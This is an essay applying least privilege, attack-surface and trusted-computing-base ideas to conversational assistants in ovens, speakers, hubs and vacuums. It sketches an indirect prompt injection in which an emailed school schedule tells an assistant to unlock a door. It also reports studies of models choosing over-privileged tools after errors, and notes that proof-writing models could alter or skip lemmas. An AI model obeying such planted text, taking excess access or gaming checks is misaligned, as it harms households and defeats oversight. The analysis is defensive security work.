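# Conversational models in household devices, judged by least privilege

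## Least privilege, trusted software and appliances that talk

Least privilege is the computer security rule that each component of a system should hold only the permissions its job needs. A permission lets a component do a specific thing, such as read a microphone, start a heater or send a message. Computer scientists worked out the rule in the 1970s for large machines that many people shared. It now applies to household devices because manufacturers put general conversational models into refrigerators, televisions, speakers and toys, or connect those products to such models over the internet. A conversational model is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that accepts open-ended speech or text and answers on any subject. An oven needs very little of that ability to do its job, so under the rule the maker of a talking oven has to justify each thing it can do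 besides cook.

Here, a household device is a connected appliance, television, vacuum, toy, speaker or hub (a box that passes commands to other devices) that people use at home. The term excludes phones and laptops because people buy them as general computers and their job has no fixed limits, though a phone still matters when it controls something in the house. Speakers are harder to judge than refrigerators because a maker may sell a speaker specifically for people to talk to, which makes conversation part of its job.

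### Where the model sits

The model can run on the device's own chip, so sound and pictures need not leave the house. Samsung's earlier Family Hub refrigerators worked this way for pictures, though not for conversation. Samsung (2025) says their recogniser could identify up to 37 kinds of fresh food, plus 50 packaged products that the owner had registered.

Alternatively, the device can be a microphone and loudspeaker for a model in the cloud, running in the data centres of the maker or its supplier. Amazon's Echo speakers work this way. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, the chips in the newest Echos do some speech, audio and image processing on the device, while Alexa reaches its language models through an Amazon cloud service. The maker can replace the model without modifying the speaker, so a product can gain conversation long after someone bought it. Morgan (2026) reported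 in *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live* that Google was extending its free-flowing conversation mode to first-generation speakers.

In the remaining arrangement, the device has no model and perhaps no microphone, and an assistant on a phone, speaker or hub sends it commands. Amazon (2026) announced an October range that included a $99.99 Echo Dot with a built-in hub that connects to lights, locks and thermostats. A family that links an ordinary connected lock to an Echo Dot may have given a conversational model the ability to operate the front door.

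One product can fit two arrangements at once, as the Echo Dot does, but the distinction is still useful because the arrangement determines where the permissions are. If everything runs in the device, a tester can examine it on a bench. If the model runs in the cloud, the maker can change the important software overnight. If an outside assistant gives the commands, the lock can check that a command came from the right account but not what prompted it.

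### One request, handled twice

Before conversational models there was narrow voice control, which maps speech to a fixed list of commands and can do nothing else. For example, a person in the kitchen might say "set the oven to 180 degrees for forty minutes".

A narrow system turns the sound into words and looks for a match among its stored patterns. It finds one with two blanks, temperature and time, fills them in, checks that both numbers are in range and sends the command. If the oven accepts 50 to 250 degrees in steps of five, and any whole number of minutes from 1 to 180, there are 41 temperatures and 180 times, or 7,380 possible heating commands, and a tester can try them all. The system can mishear a request (fourteen for forty, say), but the result is still one of those commands or an error beep. A question about what to serve with lamb also produces an error beep, because it matches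 no stored pattern.

A conversational model takes in the sentence along with the earlier conversation, the maker's written instructions, and perhaps a calendar or a web page. It then generates text, part of which can be a command to another program. Alexa+, Amazon's current assistant, controls products from Philips Hue and Roborock and books restaurant tables through what Amazon calls "experts", which are groups of programs and instructions for each type of task. For the plain oven request, the result should be the same as before, with a pleasant sentence added. The model is more useful when the person says instead that the lasagne is frozen and the guests arrive at seven. No stored pattern covers that, but the model can work out a temperature and a starting time. However, nobody can list in advance everything the model might say, or every wording that would lead it to start the oven.

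The model makes what people can say to the oven, and what it says back, open-ended, but doesn't by itself add to what the oven can do. If the oven accepts only those 7,380 commands, the model can't make it carry out any others. The range of actions grows only if the maker separately decides to connect the model to shopping, messages or the front door.

### The principles of 1975

In an internal note, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, Saltzer (1973) credited the idea of least privilege to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Multics was an early computer system for many simultaneous users. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote the version that textbooks still repeat in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, saying that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". "Privilege"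 here is an older word for permission, and a component with more permissions than its job needs is overprivileged.

The reasons for least privilege apply readily to a house. Fewer permissions limit the damage from an accident or error, so if the refrigerator has no access to the door lock, no fault in the refrigerator can open the door. They also leave less to investigate, since nobody needs to examine the refrigerator's software after a break-in through that door.

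Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles in all, on the ground that no one knew how to build a system without flaws. Five of the others bear directly on appliances:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple enough for people to inspect it line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse everything except what a rule expressly allows, because a mistake in such a rule usually shows up as a refusal, which someone notices, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through in silence.
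- Complete mediation: check every access to every object for authority, which also means knowing who made each request (no small matter for a speaker that anyone in the room can address).
- Least common mechanism: share as little machinery as possible among users who all depend on it, since one cloud service for millions of homes can fail or leak for all of them.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection easy to use and close to the owner's own picture of it, so that people apply it correctly without thinking.

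Saltzer and Schroeder applied the last of these to the controls over protection, so being easy to talk to isn't enough to satisfy it. An owner who can chat with an oven but can't find out whether it may order groceries is no better off in this respect. The other two principles, open design and separation of privilege, call for mechanisms that don't depend on secrecy and, where feasible, require two keys instead of one.

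Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings". A violation is a sign of possible trouble, and the designer should make sure that the trouble is unimportant or that the design accounts for it. So a refrigerator does not fail merely because cooling requires no conversation, but its maker should explain why it has a conversational model.

Some of the principles have also lasted better than others. Smith (2012), comparing them with later textbooks and practice, found least privilege thriving but put simplicity, complete mediation and psychological acceptability among the principles that no longer play a central part. He argues that simplicity declined because companies depend on selling improvements, and each improvement adds complexity. That explanation fits the appliance trade fairly well. His case against complete mediation seems weaker for kitchen appliances. Smith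 was thinking of networks in which firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products each make part of the decision and none has enough information to decide alone. In an oven, every heating command can be made to pass through a controller, which is an obvious place to put a check.

A related rule, least functionality, limits what a system can do at all. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes it as control CM-7. The control requires organisations to configure a system to provide only essential capabilities, and to prohibit or restrict the functions, software and connections they have named as unnecessary or unsafe. The accompanying discussion recommends one function per component where feasible, because providing several services from one component can be convenient but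 raises risk.

The two rules can give different answers about the same product. An oven with a recipe chat that has no connection to the heating element does well on least privilege, at least as far as heat is concerned, but may still fail on least functionality if the chat is not essential. CM-7 does not settle whether it is, because NIST leaves each organisation to define its essential capabilities. A household has no security department to do this, so in practice the manufacturer, which also sells the feature, decides.

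### Four terms from security engineering

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the system's security rules. It is called "trusted" because people have to rely on it, whether or not it is trustworthy. Suppose the rule is that the front door opens only for people who live in the house. With a keypad lock, the base is the keypad, a chip, a short program and a motor. If a speaker can open the same lock by voice, the base also includes the microphone, the speech recogniser, the conversational model and the cloud service behind them, which can amount to far more software than anyone could read.

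A reference monitor is the part of a system that allows or refuses each attempted action. Every action must pass through it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse completely. In an oven, it might be a fixed program in the controller that refuses to heat beyond 250 degrees or with the door open, whether the command came from the knob, an app or a model. A small fixed program that stands between a model and a device is called a checking layer. An instruction telling the model to keep the oven below 250 degrees is not a checking layer, because the model may not follow it. A checking layer enforces only the rules it contains, so this one would not stop the oven from coming on at 200 degrees in an empty house.

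NIST's glossary entry *attack surface* defines the term as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. On an old television, those points were roughly the aerial, the sockets and the receiver for the remote control. A television with an assistant adds a network connection, an online account and a microphone that picks up anyone within earshot. If the assistant reads web pages or messages, the people who write them can also send it input.

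A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, the program that translates programmers' code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and named the billing file as the place to put it. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file. As Hardy tells it, the code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the company added the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the company, and no way to keep the two apart.

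A household assistant can end up in the same position. In announcing Alexa+ for all US customers, Amazon (2026) invited them to email school schedules to the assistant, which adds the dates to the family calendar. Suppose a schedule contained a line telling the assistant to unlock the back door at three o'clock. The assistant may have the right to unlock the door even though the writer of that line does not. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for cases where a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads for its user. Testing would show whether Alexa+ would obey such a line. Hardy's remedy was to give a program each object together with the right to use it, and to have the program state which right it was using. Under that scheme, an assistant asked to read a school schedule would receive only the right to add calendar entries for that task.

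### What is on sale in late 2026

Alexa+ runs on language models from Amazon and from Anthropic, another AI developer, and is included in US Prime memberships or costs $19.99 a month. Amazon offers it on speakers, displays, televisions and tablets, and says in its overview that the assistant "can converse about virtually any topic". AWS puts the number of Alexa devices at over 600 million, but this figure does not measure how many owners hold open conversations with them. Amazon's October range also includes a children's Echo Dot and a speaker with a camera that can recognise a cereal box and help reorder it. Google is moving its speakers and displays from the older Google Assistant to Gemini for Home. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) summarises Google's November changes, which include quicker responses to common household commands and more expressive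 storytelling. The same assistant now switches off lights and tells bedtime stories. Samsung's Family Hub refrigerators have taken spoken commands through Bixby, its own assistant, for years. In December 2025 Samsung announced the first one with Google's Gemini built in, and said Gemini would recognise food, including packaged food that the owner has not registered. A refrigerator advertised with Gemini therefore does not necessarily use it for conversation.

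### Two questions to keep apart

One question about any of these products is which permissions it should have. This question arises even without a language model, since an oven with narrow voice control is overprivileged if it can also read the household's contacts. Least privilege gives a fairly direct answer, and a checking layer can enforce much of it.

The other question is whether a general model should be in the device at all. Least functionality is a better guide here than least privilege, because restricting the model's permissions doesn't settle the question. A toy may have only a microphone, a loudspeaker and a connection to a model, with no control over locks or heaters, and a child may still spend an hour a day talking to it.

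## Listing the permissions the job needs and those conversation adds

To apply least privilege to an appliance, begin with one sentence that states its job and leaves out how people will control it. "Cook food at a chosen temperature for a chosen time" works for an oven. "Help the family in the kitchen" doesn't, because almost any permission could serve it. Then list what the device must be able to use to do that job:

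- sensors, such as a thermometer or a microphone
- parts that move, heat or lock
- stored data
- accounts through which it can act
- network destinations
- memory that lasts after the task ends

Anything the device can use that isn't on the list is excess, and the maker should remove it or explain it.

Each entry should name an action as well as a thing. Saltzer and Schroeder treat permission to read as separate from permission to write. An oven that can read the family calendar can find out when the guests arrive, but it would need write permission to delete the invitation. Accounts need the most care because one login can carry many permissions. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling other programs), notes that agents often hold tokens, or stored credentials, for mail, payments and cloud services, and that overly broad tokens make misuse more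 harmful. "Grocery account" is therefore too vague an entry, and "add items to the basket" and "pay" should be on separate lines.

### The list for an oven

This is the oven described earlier. Its owner can also start it from a phone app, and its maker sends it software updates, so it needs a network connection even without speech. The right-hand column describes a plausible full-featured assistant, not a particular product.

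| | Narrow voice control | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Records one command after a wake word; the sound stays in the oven | Records a whole exchange after a wake word; the sound goes to a cloud service |
| Thermometer, door switch | Read | Read |
| Camera | None | Photograph the dish to identify it |
| Heating element | Start, within the fixed limits; stop | The same |
| Loudspeaker | Beeps and a few recorded phrases | Any sentence |
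| Stored data | Read and change saved cooking programmes | The same, plus read the family calendar and change the shopping list |
| Accounts | The owner's account with the oven maker | The same, plus an assistant account and a grocery account that can place orders |
| Network destinations | The maker's server | The same, plus the model service, the grocer and any web page |
| Lasting memory | Clock settings and saved programmes | The same, plus past conversations and facts about the household |

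The heating line is the same in both columns. Nearly all the differences are in what information the oven can obtain, whom it can contact and what it can say.

Only some of those differences come from conversation itself. Talking with a model in the cloud requires sending sound out of the house over a connection to the service that runs the model, and a loudspeaker that can produce any sentence. It doesn't require the calendar, the grocery account, the open web, the camera or a memory of last month's conversations, which the maker adds to make the assistant more useful. An oven with the same model and none of these extras is a different product, called a plain-chat oven here.

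The narrow column also includes a microphone, which the job as stated doesn't require because a knob can set the temperature. The maker can defend the microphone as a convenience, or as a necessity for someone who can't see the dial, but must justify it like everything else on the list.

### A vacuum and a hub

A robot vacuum's job is to clean the floor without getting stuck or falling downstairs. It needs its wheel, brush and suction motors, sensors for bumps and drops, a way to navigate, a stored map, and a connection for its app and updates. It doesn't need a microphone, although DJI fitted one to its vacuum. A general assistant would let someone say "clean up the rice I dropped by the high chair", which is easier than drawing a rectangle on a phone. To act on that request, the model needs the map with the rooms labelled, and perhaps the pictures from the navigation camera. If the model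 runs in the cloud, the vacuum has to upload images of the inside of the house that it could otherwise have kept on the device.

The hub is harder, because it can't do its job without broad permissions. *P3CRID* (Kulkarni, Mylonas and Vidalis, 2026) cites a UK government figure of nine connected devices in the average home. If each accepts four commands, the hub's list has 36 lines, all of them legitimate. *P3CRID* also describes how one spoken request can set off a chain, with an assistant turning on a camera that then switches on a light. Because a home's attack surface, as the paper notes, grows and shrinks as the owner adds or removes devices and integrations, a list drawn up on the day of purchase will soon be wrong.

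For a hub, it makes more sense to list permissions for each request. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) offers a suitable measure, the number of medium- and high-risk tools (programs the model can call) visible to an agent at each step. When someone asks the hub to dim a lamp, the lock tool should not be visible. The paper also measures how often the tool the agent needs next is visible, because a hub that hid every tool would score perfectly on risk but be unable to control any device.

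### When the platform can't express the list

A maker or an app developer can carefully list the permissions a job needs and still be unable to keep to them. The best evidence comes from SmartThings, Samsung's hub-based home-automation platform, which let outside developers write small apps for locks, lights and alarms. For *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, Fernandes, Jung and Prakash (2016) downloaded the source code of 499 of the 521 apps on offer in July 2015. For each app, they identified the commands and readings it had access to but its code did not use.

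SmartThings sorted commands and readings into 64 bundles, and an app had to request a whole bundle. The lock bundle contained both "lock" and "unlock", so an app that only locked the door automatically could also unlock it. At least 276 of the 499 apps, or 55%, were overprivileged in this way.

The second fault was worse, because developers could do nothing about it. Once an owner let an app use a device, the app received every bundle the device supported, including those it had never requested. An app that requested only a lock's battery level could also open the lock and set new entry codes. This fault affected 213 apps, or 43%, and an app could have both faults at once. Fernandes and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of 940 Android phone apps. A third of those apps were overprivileged, and developer confusion was a main cause, whereas much of the excess privilege in SmartThings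 came from the platform's design.

Sixty-eight apps had come to depend on the extra permissions, using commands from bundles they had not requested. One that woke people gently by brightening their lights also changed the colour. Changing the colour is harmless, but such uses meant that Samsung could no longer remove the extra permissions without breaking apps that people liked.

To show what the extra access could allow, the researchers wrote a battery monitor that waited for the owner to set a new door code and then sent it out by text message. They also described a battery monitor to 22 SmartThings users. Seventeen were interested in installing it and 20 would have let it monitor the door lock, but only three realised it could leak the codes. The sample is small and made up of enthusiasts, though enthusiasts ought to be better than most people at spotting the problem.

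All of these apps were ordinary fixed programs, so the study is no evidence against conversational models. It does show that reading an app's requests is not enough to know what it can do, since the platform may have granted more. It also suggests that the oven table should list "start" and "stop" on separate lines instead of one. Fernandes and colleagues point out that switching an oven on at a random time can cause a fire, while switching it off may only leave the food uncooked. A living-room speaker that only needs to stop the oven should therefore not have permission to start it.

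However, finer permissions can mean more work for owners. AllJoyn, a rival system at the time, let owners set separate rules for each part of a device, which the researchers judged too much work for ordinary users. Apple's HomeKit, by contrast, gave an app access to either all the home devices or none. The researchers suggested grouping commands by risk to give owners a few meaningful choices. An oven's maker could do nearly all of that work before the sale.

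### Giving the permissions weights

A count of permissions treats reading the clock and starting the heater as equals. A better comparison needs weights, and computer scientists have a method for assigning them. Manadhata and Wing, in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, divide the things an attacker could use into three sets:

- Entry and exit points are the functions in a program that receive data from outside or send data out. They can be indirect. If an oven's assistant reads a recipe page and passes the temperature to the heating function, the heating function is an indirect entry point for whoever wrote the page.
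- Channels are the means of connecting to the system, such as a network socket.
- Untrusted data items are stored things that last between sessions and that both the system and an outsider can get at, such as a shared file.

One system has a larger attack surface than a similar one if it has everything the other has in all three sets, and something more in at least one. Manadhata and Wing prove that, if everything else is equal, including their surroundings, the larger system is open to every potential attack on the smaller one and at least one more. A "potential attack" in their model is any sequence of events in which the system takes something in or sends something out, so the theorem shows that the larger system has more openings but not how many of them would work.

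An opening gets more weight if an attacker could do more damage through it, and less if the attacker must first acquire more access. Manadhata and Wing estimate a function's damage potential from the privileges it runs with, and the attacker's effort from the access rights required. The usual score divides damage by effort for each item and adds up the results separately for functions, channels and data. The later *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* builds on the same ratio but also uses public records of known vulnerabilities, and gives a single score between 0 and 1.

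The table below scores the ovens on scales from 1 (low) to 4 (high). The ratings are guesses, made only to show the arithmetic. The table omits the camera and the shopping list for brevity, which slightly favours the full assistant.

| Item | Damage ÷ effort | Which ovens have it |
|---|---|---|
| Function: take a spoken command | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | All |
| Function: take a command from the app | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | All |
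| Function: install an update | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | All |
| Function: exchange speech and replies with the model service | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | Plain-chat and full assistant |
| Function: read a web page | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | Full assistant |
| Function: read the calendar | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | Full assistant |
| Function: place a grocery order | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | Full assistant |
| Channel: microphone | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | All |
| Channel: link to the maker's server | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | All |
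| Channel: link to the model service | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | Plain-chat and full assistant |
| Channel: link to the open web | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | Full assistant |
| Data: saved cooking programmes | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | All |
| Data: remembered conversations | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | Full assistant |
| Data: family calendar | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | Full assistant |

The narrow oven scores 2.5 for functions, 1.5 for channels and 0.5 for data. The full assistant scores 7, 4 and 2.5. The plain-chat oven scores 3, 2 and 0.5, much closer to the narrow one. On these ratings, most of the increase comes from the web, calendar, grocery and memory features, and little comes from the model.

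Someone who thinks planting a malicious web page takes more effort could halve both web ratios, and the full assistant would still score 6 for functions and 3 for channels. The ovens would stay in the same order whatever the ratings, provided that shared items get the same rating in each oven, because each list contains everything on the one before it. Shared items might need different ratings, however. A general model might notice that a command to heat an empty oven at three in the morning is odd, which would make spoken commands harder to abuse than in the narrow system, but it might also be easier to persuade.

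The method has another limit for household use. In their own estimates, Manadhata and Wing included only technical damage, such as an attacker gaining privileges, though they say the framework could include other kinds. An estimate for an oven would also have to include physical damage such as fire.

### Permission and capability

The plain-chat oven's low score leads to the main objection to using least privilege against conversational models, which is that the principle limits a program's permissions but not its capabilities. In AI, a capability is something a model is able to do if it has the means, while a permission is access that someone has granted it. (Confusingly, security writers also use "capability" for kinds of permission. Saltzer and Schroeder use it for an unforgeable ticket that proves a right of access, and SmartThings used it for its bundles of commands.) Suppose one kitchen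 timer contains a model that can write software and discuss medieval history but may only set the timer. Another contains a simple pattern matcher that may set the timer and read the household's contacts. By least privilege, the timer with the large model is the better design.

This objection is correct, except that the model in the timer holds more than one permission. It also needs a microphone, a loudspeaker and, if it runs in the cloud, a way to send sound out. But a narrow system needs a microphone too, and some narrow systems send speech to a cloud recogniser, so the difference in permissions is small.

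One possible reply is that a capable model will make poor use of whatever permissions it has, and there is good evidence that many do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks, mostly from office and technical work. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could complete it. The first call to a narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, which is common in household devices. Six of the models used a broad tool before trying every narrow one in more than 30% of the tasks. The worst, the small open model Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%. Three models did so in under 10%, but the errors made a large difference even for one of these, GPT-5.2. It chose a broad tool at the outset in 5 tasks, in 13 after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

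Telling the model which tools are powerful helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 tasks on eight models with a label on each tool showing its privilege level. The labels cut the premature use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not reduce it. On most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a broad tool until every narrow tool had failed once. In the best-performing configuration, combining labels with a written instruction to prefer minimal permissions raised the share of tasks completed without a broad tool from 18.8% to 51.1%, which left nearly half the tasks either unfinished or done with more power than they needed. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement outside enforcement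 but can't replace it.

Both studies give good reasons to take away tools a model doesn't need, but not to leave the model out of the device, because a model that can only set a timer has no broader tool to choose. There are three other possible reasons to leave it out.

Economy of mechanism is the most familiar of these principles. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for it is that normal use doesn't reveal mistakes that open unwanted paths, since people don't normally try those paths (reproduced for a computer security course in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). Finding such mistakes takes line-by-line inspection, which nobody can do on a large language model. However, the argument applies with most force to the mechanism that does the protecting. The model's size matters much less if a small checking layer alone decides whether the oven may heat. The argument applies in full if the model decides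 whose voice counts, or whether it is safe to heat an oven with nobody home, because the model is then part of the protection.

Least functionality applies more directly, since a timer doesn't need to discuss medieval history. Its weakness is that in practice the maker decides which functions are essential, and can simply include conversation. Even a model that can only talk, with no control over devices or accounts, could do harm by influencing the people who hear it, and a list of heaters, locks and accounts doesn't capture that risk.

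The remaining argument is that general assistants attract extra permissions over time, which is plausible. An oven that takes only cooking commands just beeps when someone says "add eggs to the shopping list". A general model can interpret the request but has to refuse it, and each refusal gives the maker a reason to connect another account. Amazon's assistant already books tables and reads school schedules, and agents elsewhere often hold mail and payment tokens. The 68 SmartThings apps show how hard it is to revoke a permission once something useful depends on it. But none of this evidence compares the same appliance with and without a general model, so it can't show that the model caused the growth. A tester could make that comparison by listing an oven's permissions before its maker adds a conversational model, and again a year later.

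## Counting the software that must work correctly

A limit on an oven's permissions holds only if the software that enforces it works. That software is called the trusted computing base, and its size depends on the rule being enforced. It differs greatly between two rules for an oven. The overheating rule is that the oven must never get hot enough to damage itself or the cupboards around it. The request rule is that it must start heating only when someone who lives in the house has asked it to.

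### From sound to heating element

The table traces the earlier request, 180 degrees for forty minutes, from the microphone to the heating element. The last two columns show whether a fault at each step could start the oven when nobody asked.

| Link | Job | Narrow voice control | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake word detector | Starts a recording after one set word | Yes, if the word and then a command come from the television | Yes, in the same way |
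| Speech recogniser | Turns sound into words | Yes, by turning other talk into a command | Yes, in the same way |
| Interpreter | Works out what the words call for | Yes; it is a short list of patterns | Yes; it is a conversational model |
| Command program | Packs mode, temperature and time into a message | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud service | Passes on app commands and updates; for the assistant, also runs the recogniser and model | Yes, through the app or a bad update | Yes, through those or a spoken request |
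| User account | Shows that a command comes from the owner's app or assistant | Yes, if a stranger gets in | Yes, and the assistant can use it too |
| Firmware (the oven's built-in software) | Reads the thermometer and door switch; turns the element on and off | Yes | Yes |
| Thermal cut-off | Breaks the heater's circuit at a set temperature, without software | No | No |

Seven of the eight links belong to the trusted base for the request rule in both designs, so the count doesn't distinguish them. Even the narrow oven's recogniser may well be a small neural network that nobody can fully inspect, and the oven's maker can replace its firmware remotely. The designs differ mainly in the interpreter. Only the words someone has just spoken can mislead a pattern matcher, while a calendar entry can also mislead a conversational model.

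The overheating rule gives a much shorter list. Once the oven is on, only the firmware and the cut-off affect how hot it gets, and either can prevent overheating alone. The firmware turns the element off at 250 degrees, and the cut-off breaks the circuit if the firmware leaves the element on. A conversational model can't break this rule unless it can change the firmware. But the cut-off won't protect a plastic tray that someone left inside at 180 degrees, which is a normal oven temperature, so the request rule has to cover that case.

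### How small trusted software can get

Computer scientists have spent decades cutting trusted software down to a size that people can check. Their best-known result is seL4, a microkernel, or minimal operating-system core, that keeps other programs apart and controls what each can reach. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the C code always follows a detailed mathematical specification, and a computer checked the proof.

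The proof took a lot of work for such a small program, even though specialists had designed the kernel to be easy to verify. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof covered 7,500 lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines, about 27 for each line of code. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years. The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and student projects before verification began in earnest and 144 during verification.

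The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* describes later extensions of the proof to binary code and high-level security properties. Klein and colleagues moved decisions about memory allocation out of the kernel, but noted that the program making those decisions was still part of the trusted base. Likewise, a conversational model that a maker moves from the oven to a data centre is still part of the trusted base if its mistakes can start the oven.

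Flicker, a research system, excludes even the operating system from the software that must work correctly. It pauses the operating system, runs one small piece of sensitive code under the processor's protection, erases the traces and then lets the operating system resume. The sensitive code relies on as few as 250 additional lines (McCune, Parno and colleagues, 2008). Running it on Xen, a program that keeps several operating systems apart on one machine, would have added almost 50,000 lines, plus an operating system that could run to millions.

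Flicker's guarantees exclude attacks that only stop the machine, since a hostile operating system can always turn off the power. An oven maker could make the same exclusion for attacks that keep the oven from starting, which only spoil dinner. But an oven that fails to turn off can cause a fire, so the timer that ends cooking belongs in the trusted part.

Conversational models are much larger. Developers measure them in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Models with downloadable parameters give an idea of the range, though household assistants may use models of other sizes. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. A much smaller current model, described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), has 31,749,975,232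 parameters, or about 3.6 million for every line of C in seL4. Reading the smaller model's parameters at one per second, day and night, would take about a thousand years.

The ratio is a little unfair, because a parameter is a number and not an instruction, and the program that runs the model can be fairly short. Size is also a lesser obstacle to review than the lack of a definite purpose for each parameter. A reviewer can say what a line of C should do, such as turn off the element above 250 degrees, but a parameter with the value 0.0137 contributes to many unrelated answers, so a reviewer could not call it right or wrong. Researchers can trace some of a model's behaviour to patterns inside it, but this is much less thorough than line-by-line inspection.

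A proof of correctness also needs a specification of what the program should do. Klein and colleagues had one for the kernel, but nobody has a mathematical specification of "understands what people in a kitchen want", so nobody can prove that even a small model does this correctly. Mathematicians can prove narrower properties of some neural networks, for instance that small changes to an input don't change the output, but the request rule needs much more than that.

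Testing isn't enough when someone is deliberately looking for failures. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a guard correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The paper also objects that the same prompt can produce different outputs. That seems less important, because a developer can switch off the randomness, and nobody can analyse the model even then.

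### 86,400 commands against any sentence

What comes out of the model is far easier to check. Consider a better-equipped oven than the earlier one, with 8 cooking modes, 45 temperature steps (30 to 250 degrees in fives) and a timer that runs from 1 to 240 minutes:

8 × 45 × 240 = 86,400 possible heating commands.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a test rig that sent one command a second would get through the whole list in a day. A program that only checks the values would finish in a moment. It confirms that the mode exists, that the temperature is one of the 45 steps and that the time is a whole number from 1 to 240. The maker can also look for bad combinations, such as the grill at full heat for four hours, and remove them from the list.

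A tester cannot try every possible free-text input. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ ten-word sequences, and testing a billion a second would take more than 30 trillion years. Most are nonsense, but the model accepts them too. Real requests also draw on a larger vocabulary, vary in length and follow earlier conversation, which is part of the model's input.

So a maker can check every command the oven might receive without knowing how the model chose it. This is cheap for security work. Trustworthy Systems quotes an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for certification at a high, though not the highest, level. At that rate, a 300-line range check would cost $300,000, or $3 an oven over a run of 100,000. But a range check will also pass the 86,399 other settings within the allowed range when someone has asked for just one.

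### When a model can leave the trusted base

A secure system can include an untrusted component if its designers isolate it, let it communicate only through messages, and put a small trusted wrapper around those messages. For example, a laptop can keep private files on an untrusted server if a short program encrypts each file before sending it and checks each returned file for alterations. The server's millions of lines of code are then outside the trusted base for secrecy and integrity, but still in it for availability, because the server can lose the files. Isolation alone wouldn't be enough, because a model that couldn't send messages to the oven would be safe but couldn't help with cooking.

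Language models already work this way in mathematics. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write proofs about software. The small core of Coq, a proof-checking program, accepted or rejected each attempt, and the model had up to thirty tries at each lemma (an intermediate result). The model proved all 4,257 lemmas in the main modules of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts share memory. Nobody had to trust the model, because the checker would reject a wrong proof.

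Even there, the core check wasn't enough. A model could drop a lemma, alter it, or end a proof with a command that makes Coq assume the result. Kan and colleagues therefore added checks that block such commands and confirm that every lemma is still present and unchanged. An oven has a similar problem, since a valid command may not be the one someone asked for.

The proofs also make small trusted programs look more practical. Verifying seL4 took experts years, and a model can now do much of that kind of work without help. People still have to specify what the program should do, but for a range check that takes perhaps a page.

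The wrapper takes a model out of an oven's trusted base only if every route from the model to the heating element passes through the check. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, depends on the same condition and lists as a limitation that agents may already have credentials or direct file access that bypass the checks. An assistant that sends its commands through the check but can also log in to the maker's update server is still in the trusted base.

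The check must also work without a language model. *AgentKernel* does not meet this requirement, because its trusted base includes the language models that two of its layers use to judge content and actions. Its discussion of open problems raises the possibility of removing one of them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) is stricter. Its trusted base consists of a parser, a policy engine, an information-flow checker, tool adapters and a log, none of which may depend on a language model. Actions that need special permission must then pass fixed checks even if an attacker fully controls the model that plans them.

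The hardest condition to meet is that the check must have the information its rule depends on. A temperature limit needs only the temperature. The request rule depends on whether a resident asked, and a message containing "180 degrees, forty minutes" doesn't show whether one did. *PerMIT* (2026), a wrapper design for protecting the stored memory of AI agents, has theorems that hold for a single user even if the models work against that user. But the theorems rely on an authenticated channel that separates what the user types from pasted text and the output of tools. A kitchen microphone has no equivalent, because it picks up the owner's voice and the television through the same channel. *PerMIT* also doesn't cover wrong choices among values that the user has supplied or approved. An oven could, for example, bake the meringue at the temperature meant for the potatoes.

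One possible remedy is to use outside information. Christodorescu and colleagues cite SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. This might reduce mistakes, but an oven would then need access to someone's browsing history, which is hard to justify under least privilege.

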